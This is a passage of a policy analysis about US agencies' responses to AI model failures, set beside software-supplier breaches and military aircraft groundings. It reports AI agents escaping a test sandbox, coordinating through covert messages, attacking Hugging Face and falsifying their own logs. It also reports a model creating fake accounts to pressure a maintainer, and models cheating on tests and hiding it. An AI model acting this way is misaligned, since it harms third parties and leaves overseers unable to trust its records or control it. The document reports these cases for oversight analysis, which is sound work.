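The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, at first reacted more strongly. It was about to announce a deal for Grok when managers told staff to remove it. Futurism reported that managers gave no clear official reason, but two employees blamed the Hitler posts. In August the GSA approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without Grok. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* recounts that Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the agency's purchasing arm, then emailed his staff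 that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH," meaning the White House. The GSA signed a deal in September, and an official said its AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. If the team ran those tests after the email, it would have known that the White House wanted Grok approved.

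This is the closest any US agency is known to have come to dropping a model over its conduct. The agency was civilian and had not yet bought the model, and its decision lasted only weeks.

Grok failed again in January 2026, when it flooded Musk's social network X with sexual images. Researchers estimated that it made more than three million, including more than 23,000 of children, and state attorneys general and US allies opened investigations. By then government officials were writing warnings. A GSA team told the agency's leaders that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations." The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government standards. Johnson resigned in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become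 an afterthought.

About ten days later, the Pentagon confirmed an agreement to use Grok on classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude. Relying on one model probably made the department less selective about the next one. That can't explain the agreement of July 2025, when the Pentagon had no such need.

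The officials who bought Grok had some reasonable arguments. The January images were mostly a failure of safeguards, because users asked for them and the model complied. A version that helps staff with documents would rarely face such requests. Officials also found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games. But the government's testers had found that false or slanted data corrupted Grok more easily than it corrupted other models, a weakness that matters more to a military customer. It is unknown whether the Pentagon made xAI fix this. The GSA put xAI's logo on a website where federal employees can try different models, but as of late February it had not made Grok available there.

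### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them and broke into another company while doing so. This behavior is much closer to the misalignment that worries AI researchers.

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they could all install software through a shared store. Some of them noticed that they could leave messages for one another by creating folders in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and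 collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the incident for METR.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit them because they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had built no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many joined despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned task.

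According to OpenAI (2026), the agents reached the internet through a flaw in the software store that the store's maker did not know about, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI thought its models were after the answers to the test, a slightly different explanation from the investigators'.

An agency should probably worry most about what the agents did to their own records, because a counterintelligence officer who plans to watch a model by recording everything it does needs those recordings to be accurate. The agents looked for ways to edit or delete the logs of their work, and some found a way to run one command while the log showed another. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale.

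Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable," to read most of the transcripts, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that the company removed almost nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

### ChatGPT Mil, 41 days after the disclosure

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. It shut down the more capable of the models involved, an internal prototype, and paused some of its AI training for two weeks. When it announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks, were still on hold, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI said it also paused training because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical"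 cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules.

The White House knew about the attack early. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, an official told Reuters, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The Pentagon announced no review. On August 31, it opened ChatGPT Mil to its staff, and an official told Vincent, "We are moving at wartime speed." The launch came 41 days after OpenAI's disclosure and five days after METR published its investigation.

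Slow certification is the more likely cause of the delay, but a quiet review is still possible. In June an OpenAI official had expected the launch in early July, so it was already late when OpenAI disclosed the attack. Grok, which had nothing to do with the attack, reached the portal on the same day. But Nextgov reported no reason for the delay, and after July the NSA had an obvious reason to take more care over its usual check for ways a model could escape.

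The Pentagon had a good case for going ahead. OpenAI had turned off production safeguards for the test and trained or adjusted the models to refuse fewer hacking requests. One of the two models no longer runs. The Pentagon may not have received the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, since federal users still had GPT-5.4 in June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*. A chatbot that drafts travel forms on an unclassified network also has few opportunities to attack anyone.

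The case is weaker for OpenAI's separate agreement to put its models on classified networks, where the Pentagon wants help with more than paperwork. A fault that comes from a company's training methods can turn up in its other models, and OpenAI thought its largest training runs risky enough to pause them. The fact that the incident began in a test is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, from inside the test. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The Pentagon could have asked OpenAI whether the model it was about to install had been trained in the same way as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but it has not said that it did.

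The government had been much firmer a few weeks earlier. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organizations at the government's request. That month, federal officials also forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both measures controlled who could use a powerful model. When one of the GPT-5.6 models then took part in an attack that no user had ordered, officials announced no new restriction on it.

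Regulators have been more active than the agencies that buy the models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in early December, according to Reuters.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the invented accounts

In July 2026 Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, found that no harm had resulted.

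AISI then replayed the scenario to see what would stop the model. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. An agency that relied on interviewing a model about its values would have learned little about its conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so it is hard to tell how much they had improved. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty."

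The institute had already said publicly in July that an unnamed model had tried to hack its testing systems, though that may have been a different episode. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* adds that every frontier model AISI tested had tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online, and that the models rarely admitted it afterwards. The institute cautioned that this need not reflect malice; models learn to take shortcuts that earn good scores.

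The NSA, which was still using versions of Mythos in August, had the most direct interest in these results. No public statement shows that the agency changed anything after the institute's findings. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in October because of the contract dispute, not the findings.

AISI's results are relevant to agencies even though it tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. Ordinary customers never get the model that way, but an agency that uses a model for offensive hacking presumably needs it to do things those safeguards would block. The NSA's staff know far more about containing hacking tools than most customers do, and they may give the model less freedom than AISI did, though outsiders cannot check.

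### How often the Pentagon's suppliers' models cheat

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The table lists some of its results alongside each company's position at the Pentagon.

| Model | Company | Position at the Pentagon | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
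| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Supplier | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Excluded | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Supplier | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Supplier | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Supplier | 62.8% |

The Pentagon expelled Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain, not for cheating, and one of Anthropic's models cheated about a twelfth as often as Grok. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon runs these particular versions. Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so an official who knows only that an office uses "Gemini" knows very little about how likely the model is to cheat.

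Gray Swan's results are too recent for any agency to have responded to them. They are also a weak guide to office work, since testers design such scenarios to tempt a model, and a model might score low partly because it recognizes the test. Still, a cheating rate above 50 percent would be hard to attribute to test design alone. If an agent that cheats half the time in tests cheated in only 1 percent of real sessions, about 8,700 of the 870,000 agent sessions that GenAI.mil had recorded by late May would have involved cheating. Few of those would have mattered, but an official deciding whether to let such a model change military software would want to know which ones did.

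### What Congress asked, and whom

Before the Hugging Face attack, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed the Pentagon harder about unsafe models than any other legislator. She wrote to Hegseth about Grok in September 2025, warning that a chatbot with a record of misinformation and antisemitic language could harm the department's strategic decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon's Use of Musk's Grok AI*. In a second letter, on March 15, 2026, Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through test and evaluation, as it does with other purchases, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA, the GSA and Johnson had found.

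Warren wrote again on July 6, this time about all eight companies in the classified-network agreements. She complained that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" clause, and asked what testing it did to compare the companies' models. She wanted answers by July 20. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

After that, legislators wrote mostly to OpenAI. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee sent the company a letter asking for a briefing, concerned that it had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the agents' logs and called the company's August 31 reply "insufficient." In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an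 investigation and demanded internal messages and technical records by October 1 (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

It was sensible for these legislators to start by questioning the company that had lost control of its agents, but their letters did not ask the Pentagon whether it had reconsidered a product it was weeks from launching. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, came closest to asking this. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that he called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to judge its models' safety. He evidently believed that they did not already have it, although one part of the government had given ChatGPT to three million people ten days earlier.

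In October, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill to address this gap. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would also have to report worrying new conduct within seven days of judging it serious, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

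Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the Pentagon well before ChatGPT Mil opened, if its contracts were large enough. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the May agreements are worth, so it is unclear whether they were. The bill's sponsors also want different things from it. Gillibrand spoke of missing guardrails, and Banks of stopping insiders and foreign thieves. The law would require the companies to report, but a defense secretary would still have to decide whether to switch off a model in daily use after receiving a seven-day report about it.

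## What did governments do when software suppliers failed them?

A defense secretary who learned that a model in daily use had misbehaved would have to decide what to do about it, as officials often have with ordinary software. Since 2020, flaws in widely used products have let foreign spies into US agencies, and one bad update crashed millions of computers. In the seven cases below, the government patched the product, disconnected it for a while or attached new conditions, but never ordered agencies to replace the supplier.

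The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, gave most of the orders. It can require civilian agencies, but not the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, to fix or disconnect a product within days.

### Two orders to disconnect

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that IT staff use to monitor networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the company's systems and hid malicious code in Orion updates released between March and June 2020. About 18,000 customers installed them. The White House later said the spies had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and Commerce departments. FedTech (2020) describes an intrusion lasting months at those two departments.

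On December 13, 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of SolarWinds Orion immediately. It was only the fifth emergency directive the agency had issued, according to Defense One (2020). On January 6, 2021, CISA's *ED 21-01* set out conditions for agencies that "accept the risk" of running Orion. They had to install a new version, which the NSA had examined and found free of the malicious code, and rebuild any system that had run a version containing that code. CISA also warned that the Russians now knew Orion well enough to find other flaws, which could remain in the new version, and left agencies to weigh that risk against the product's benefits.

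SolarWinds remained a federal supplier. Many agencies were still using its Web Help Desk in 2026, according to The Record's *CISA shortens patch deadline for critical Ivanti, SolarWinds bugs*, and CISA gave them only days to patch a serious flaw in it. SC Media noted that the patch was the third attempt to fix the same underlying weakness.

Ivanti makes devices that let staff reach an agency's network from outside through an encrypted connection. In January 2024 it disclosed flaws in them that attackers were already using. CISA first told agencies to apply Ivanti's workaround, but some attackers bypassed it. On January 31, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies until the end of February 2 to disconnect every device in two Ivanti product lines. The SolarWinds order was a narrower precedent, covering only certain versions of one product, although SecurityWeek's *CISA Sets 48-Hour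 Deadline for Removal of Insecure Ivanti Products* (2024) called the Ivanti order unprecedented.

Ivanti is a good counterexample to the argument that governments can't quickly drop a product they depend on. Agencies relied on the American company's devices for remote work, yet officials gave them about two days to disconnect the devices. The evidence was unusually clear, because attackers were using the devices to steal passwords at the time. CISA had to take two of its own systems offline after intruders got in through Ivanti products.

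But the order to disconnect also let agencies reconnect each device after they had reset it, rebuilt it with a newer version, and replaced its passwords and keys. A week later, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* told them to assume that a skilled intruder could leave hidden access that would survive a factory reset and lie dormant. It still let them put the devices back into service if they installed later fixes within 48 hours. Officials were therefore willing to use a product again without being sure that the remedy had worked.

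The Pentagon issued its own orders, and most of the organizations that auditors examined complied. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) describes one that did not. A network scan had missed the organization's Ivanti devices, and its inventory listed them under Juniper, an earlier manufacturer. When the Pentagon's network headquarters found the devices still running, it approved an emergency exception so the organization could use them until it could replace them.

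The organization then left the devices connected for longer than its plan allowed. The office between the organization and headquarters called itself a "middle man" and assumed that headquarters was watching. Headquarters had no process for checking and said it had to rely on the commanders below it. The audit reports no break-in through these devices, but the conditions that justified the exception had largely lapsed without anyone deciding to drop them.

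Civilian agencies were still running Ivanti devices in October 2026, when attackers exploited the sixth Ivanti flaw of the year (Greig 2026, *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited*). Investigators had found the attackers on a fully patched device. Ivanti had discovered part of the problem in June but decided it did not justify an early fix (Kapko 2026, *Ivanti misses opportunity to fix vulnerability before attackers got to work*). CISA told agencies to patch within days. On October 30 it also ordered them to patch two related flaws and, for one of them, to look for signs of a break-in (Zorz 2026, *CISA to federal agencies*).

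### Failures that agencies patched

In March 2021, Chinese hackers were breaking into Exchange, Microsoft's email software, on servers that customers ran themselves. CISA (2021) told agencies to install a patch that Microsoft had released the day before or disconnect the servers until they did.

Agencies had no such option in 2023, when the email system was in Microsoft's own cloud. Chinese hackers obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials and used it to forge credentials. They opened mailboxes at 22 organizations, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. The mailboxes included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's, MeriTalk reported. The hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails, according to CIO Dive. The State Department noticed the breach because it paid for a premium license that included detailed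 activity logs, which customers on cheaper licenses did not get.

Microsoft stopped the hackers by retiring the key and correcting the software that had accepted it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that the theft "was preventable and should never have occurred." In its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), the board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, particularly for a company that so many others depend on.

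The board could only make recommendations. It urged Microsoft to publish a reform plan, and Microsoft's president told Congress in June that the company accepted responsibility. But agencies kept Microsoft's email, and within two months of the report, two senators objected to a draft Pentagon plan to move the whole department to a more expensive Microsoft license. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

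A faulty update, rather than an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage on July 19, 2024. The company sent the update to Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows. It made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and the Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day.

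CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The company published an account of the error, and one of its executives apologized to a House subcommittee in September. CISA did not order any agency to remove Falcon. CrowdStrike kept about 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue in the following months. In 2025, FedRAMP, the federal cloud-security program, cleared CrowdStrike's platform at the strictest level.

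In July 2025 attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, broke into more than 400 organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The National Nuclear Security Administration was among the victims. Microsoft had patched the original flaws earlier that month, but the attackers got around the patch, and Microsoft had to issue another. CISA gave civilian agencies a day to act and advised them to disconnect only internet-facing servers too old to receive a fix.

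### New conditions for Microsoft's staff in China

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. For nearly a decade, Microsoft nevertheless used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon cloud systems. It hired Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' commands for them. The escorts often knew much less than the people they supervised. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Burke, 2025) quotes one escort as saying, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

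Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. But the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had given the Pentagon, and the plan did not mention engineers in China or any other foreign country.

Microsoft promised within days to stop using the China-based engineers. Hegseth sent the company a letter documenting a breach of trust and demanded an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers, according to the Department of Defense. He also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about." In September 2025 the Pentagon barred cloud suppliers from using staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to understand the systems they oversee (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation*). Congress wrote the ban into law in December.

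At the end of 2025, ProPublica asked the Pentagon what had become of the two inquiries and got no answer. Microsoft kept the federal cloud business, worth billions of dollars, that it had won while using the escorts. Eight months after the letter, the Pentagon signed up Microsoft and other companies for its classified networks.

### How often each response occurred

| Failure | Patch | Disconnection | New conditions | Replacement of the supplier |
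|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | Yes | Only until patched | No | No |
| Microsoft cloud email, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ivanti remote-access devices, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft SharePoint, 2025 | Yes | Only servers too old to patch | No | No |
| Microsoft's engineers in China, 2025 | Nothing to patch | No | Yes | No |
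| **Total** | **6** | **2 in full, 2 in part** | **3** | **0** |

Seven notorious cases are a small sample, and the table counts only orders and public decisions. It would miss an agency that quietly let a contract lapse, and it leaves out the Pentagon organization that replaced its Ivanti devices. The government has also banned products outright, but the best-known bans were on foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei.

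### Why the supplier usually stays

Microsoft sells email, document storage, login management and security tools in a single license. An agency that wants a different email system may have to pay for it on top of that license. In 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft offered the government $150 million in security services. According to crypto.news's summary of a ProPublica article, such bargains left agencies dependent on contractors over whom they had little leverage. By late 2024 federal antitrust officials were investigating Microsoft's bundling, according to a headline in ProPublica's *Zero Trust* series. AI companies have started with even lower prices, offering agencies ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents.

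Some products have no ready substitute. An agency that removed Falcon in July 2024 would have left its computers unguarded until it installed something else, and few companies run clouds approved for secret data. Even where substitutes exist, switching can take years. Six agencies that GAO reviewed moved off their old telephone and data contracts more than three years after an already extended deadline. The delay was expensive, with their bills under the largest of those contracts rising by 206 percent between February and March 2025. Replacing an office suite that staff use all day requires much more retraining than replacing phone service.

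The speed of the fixes probably matters most. CrowdStrike released its fix in 78 minutes, and Ivanti released its first patches on the day CISA ordered agencies to disconnect its devices. An official who can get a repaired product within days doesn't have to choose between keeping the supplier and leaving it. Even an agency that disconnects the product loses only two weeks of its benefits, so the government bears only a fraction of *C*, the cost of withdrawal in the argument from dependence. This helps explain how CISA could be so strict with Ivanti and still leave the company with its customers.

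A quick patch may be faulty. The repeated attempts to patch Web Help Desk and SharePoint suggest that officials accept patches largely on trust, and are no more willing to change suppliers when a patch fails.

### Where the comparison holds for AI models

The closest precedent for unverified alignment is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data that agencies adopted before anyone had checked it properly. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking how it protects information as it moves between servers, and Microsoft never fully explained. In late 2024 the reviewers wrote that they had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture," according to Slashdot's *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'*, which summarizes ProPublica's investigation.

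FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High despite officials' doubts, because the service was already deeply embedded across the government. It attached a kind of "buyer beware" notice, according to a ProPublica passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (2026). Two outside firms had recommended the product, and suppliers pay the firms that assess them, as ProPublica pointed out in an article on the lessons for buying AI. The case fits the argument from dependence well, because no test settled the officials' doubts and wide use counted in the product's favor. But the reviewers had no evidence that anyone had broken into GCC High, so the case doesn't show what they would have done with a specific warning.

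Digital escorts had a job much like that of a person who approves code written by a stronger model. Both can stop the work but may lack the skill to see why they should. The Pentagon responded by requiring escorts to understand the systems. That is sensible when the engineers are human, but it will be harder to apply to a model that writes more code in an hour than a qualified reviewer can read in a week.

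The Ivanti audit shows the risk of limiting a model instead of removing it. Limits are the obvious compromise for an agency that doubts a model it needs, but they work only if somebody enforces them. The Pentagon lost track of remote-access devices because of an old brand name, and a model inside a contractor's product is much easier to overlook, as contractors found when they searched for Claude.

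### Where it breaks

A software flaw has an identifiable location. Researchers can reproduce the attack, give the flaw a number and check whether a patch stops it. The NSA could examine the new version of Orion and confirm that the Russian code was gone, but nobody can confirm that a misplaced goal is gone by examining a frontier model's weights. The supplier's remedy is to train a new model, whose goals are also uncertain.

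AI companies release new versions every few months, and an official who has handled dozens of software flaws may mistake that remedy for a patch, install the next version and consider the matter closed. A patched device that resists the old attack is safe from that attack, but a model that stops misbehaving in the old test may only have learned to recognize the test. That may be partly why newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in the British institute's replayed scenario.

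The evidence against a misaligned model would probably be weaker too. CISA acted against Ivanti because it could see that someone was stealing passwords from federal networks. A misaligned model might leave only a slanted summary or an ordinary-looking flaw in code. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was as concrete as anything Ivanti's customers saw, but it happened at the supplier, so no agency had a compromised system of its own to disconnect.

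In one respect, models are easier to replace than most of these products, because an agency keeps its files when it switches and several companies sell rough equivalents. The Pentagon removed Claude in a little over seven months, which is quick compared with the telephone contracts. Switching helps when the fault lies with one company.

CISA's order to disconnect Ivanti products was bearable because it listed steps for reconnecting them, and most agencies could complete those steps in days. Nobody knows how to write such a list for a misaligned model, so if the doubt covered every supplier, an official who switched a model off could not tell staff when, or whether, they would get it back.

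## When do armed forces ground equipment they suspect is unsafe?

The US military has several times stopped flying aircraft it depended on, without knowing when it could fly them again. A grounding is an order to stop flying a type of aircraft until people understand a suspected fault. But the aircraft often return sooner, with extra inspections or limits on how crews may fly them.

### Four fleets

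| Aircraft | Trigger | Share of the fleet | Length | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 fighter | A jet broke apart in flight, November 2007 | All of almost 700, then only the older models | 8 days, then about 5 weeks for most older models | Inspections at first, later repairs as well |
| F-22 fighter | 12 cases of pilots with symptoms like oxygen shortage, 2008–2011 | All, about 170 | 4 months | Inspections, protective equipment, medical tests |
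| B-2 bomber | Landing accident and fire, December 2022 | All 20 | 5 months | A safety assessment of the fleet |
| V-22 Osprey | A crash that killed eight, November 2023 | All, several hundred | 3 months | Inspections, new maintenance rules, flight limits |

The Air Force returned its F-15s to flight too early. By November 21, 2007, 513 were flying again, although investigators did not yet know why one had broken up, according to FlightGlobal. General John Corley, who led Air Combat Command, conceded a "degree of risk" but pointed to the drawbacks of grounding so many frontline aircraft.

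Less than two weeks later, Corley grounded the older F-15s again after investigators found more cracks in the longerons, the long beams that hold the fuselage together. Simulations indicated that such cracks could destroy the aircraft. He had authority to ground only his own command's jets, so he recommended that the other commands ground theirs, according to Air Combat Command (2007). Investigators eventually traced the break-up to a beam thinner than its blueprint specified. FlightGlobal reported cracks in nine more jets and manufacturing defects in another 182, all still grounded. The command cleared about 60 percent of its older F-15s to fly on January 9, 2008.

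The U.S. Air Force grounded its F-22s because pilots had symptoms, and it let the aircraft fly again before it knew the cause. *F-22 fleet to resume flight operations* (U.S. Air Force, 2011) describes the conditions for their return, which included daily checks of the oxygen equipment and baseline medical tests for pilots. An advisory board then studied 14 incidents and could not explain 10 of them (Gettle, 2012, *F-22 scientific board findings announced pilot safety is priority*). By March 2012, the F-22s had flown more than 10,000 times since their return, and 99.9 percent of those flights had no breathing incident, which suggests that about ten did. The Air Force did not announce a cause until July 2012, when it chiefly blamed a faulty valve in the pilots' pressure vests.

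General Thomas Bussiere ordered the halt in B-2 flights as a "safety pause," according to Defense One's *B-2 Bomber Fleet Grounded Indefinitely* (2022). After a B-2 crashed in 2008, Air Combat Command officials explained that aircraft can still fly during a pause if a mission needs them, but not under a grounding order. The War Zone's *B-2 Spirits Return To The Sky After Six Month Grounding* (2023) reports that the president could have sent the bombers on missions at any time during the 2022 pause. The Air Force therefore gave up five months of routine flying but kept the bombers available for war.

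### What officials already knew about the Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. On November 29, 2023, one crashed off Japan after a part in its gearbox failed. A week later, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly, grounded the Ospreys of the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy. It lifted the order on March 8, 2024 (NAVAIR 2024).

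When the military cleared its Ospreys to fly again, officials said they understood better, but not completely, why the part had failed. "I have confidence that we know enough now to return to fly," said Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, who led Air Force special operations. Copp and Yamaguchi (2024), in *Military's Ospreys are cleared to return to flight*, add that the crews had also become a hazard because they had not flown for more than 90 days.

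The services managed without the Osprey, but with some difficulty. The Navy used 15 aging C-2 Greyhounds to cover its missions (Correll, 2024, *Navy surges aging C-2 Greyhound fleet amid V-22 Osprey grounding*). A Marine commander in the Pacific said his unit could still do its job, though less easily. The Marine Corps made exceptions where doing without the aircraft was harder. Nine days into the grounding, its squadron in the Red Sea had permission to fly in emergencies (USNI News, 2023). Marines in Africa flew Ospreys from mid-January, almost two months before the order ended, on missions the Department of Defense called operationally necessary.

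The services had also disagreed about earlier faults. In August 2022 the Air Force grounded its Ospreys over a clutch problem, while the Marine Corps kept flying and said its pilots could compensate.

The reviews of late 2025 are more worrying than the groundings. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports 20 deaths in four accidents since 2022 and 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. According to Newsday, the Navy's own review found that the Osprey's catastrophic risks had stayed open for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the program office had assessed gearbox risks before the 2023 crash but had not passed the findings on to the units.

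An unresolved risk does not prove neglect. The Osprey has flown about 750,000 hours, and an organization that grounded its aircraft for every known hazard would never fly. Some of the fixes were expensive and technically hard, and funding priorities kept shifting. The Navy's review still found the aircraft airworthy "under established controls," according to the U.S. Air Force's *NAVAIR releases V-22 comprehensive review findings*. GAO's recommendations remained open in July 2026, the month the Marine Corps received its last new Osprey.

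Still, the organizations that grounded the whole fleet within a week of eight deaths had kept it in service for years despite written warnings. To officials, a doubt about a model's alignment would look much more like one of those warnings than like a crash.

### The Patriot stays in service

The Patriot, a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, resembles an AI model in a targeting platform more closely than an airplane does. Its software classifies what the radar detects. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

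During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The software had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. FlightGlobal reported that the battery that hit the Tornado was working alone because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf.

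After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to limit the Patriot without switching it off. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units put their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired, but left the software in automatic mode. Then a false missile track appeared. An officer ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system immediately fired and destroyed the F-18. The officer had either forgotten or never known that the units under him were still in automatic mode.

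The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for that to be practical, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

The Army never withdrew the Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, called the Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles aimed at areas it defended. The board expected the Patriot to remain the main air and missile defense for many years and recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 times near some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, an error too rare to worry anyone in a trial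 could kill people within weeks.

People who have studied the shootdowns disagree about the remedy. Ding (2024) argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the computer malfunction, which he blames on the distance between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Hawley puts more weight on training. He had warned in 1992 that crews were learning to trust the automatic mode too much, and wrote that an inadequately trained crew makes a weapon "a de facto fully automated system." The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a crew that never talks to the programmers is unlikely to learn where the software fails.

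By 2017 the Army was teaching operators to question the system, and the Air Force still controlled when it fired. But training was not much longer than before, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

### Would a model meet the same conditions?

Each aircraft grounding began with an indisputable sign of trouble, such as a wreck or a pilot struggling to breathe. The F-22 order was based on the weakest signal, 12 reports in three years, and is the best evidence that a military will act before it can explain a problem. But those pilots knew something was wrong with them, while someone reading an intelligence summary slanted by an AI model would have no symptoms to alert them.

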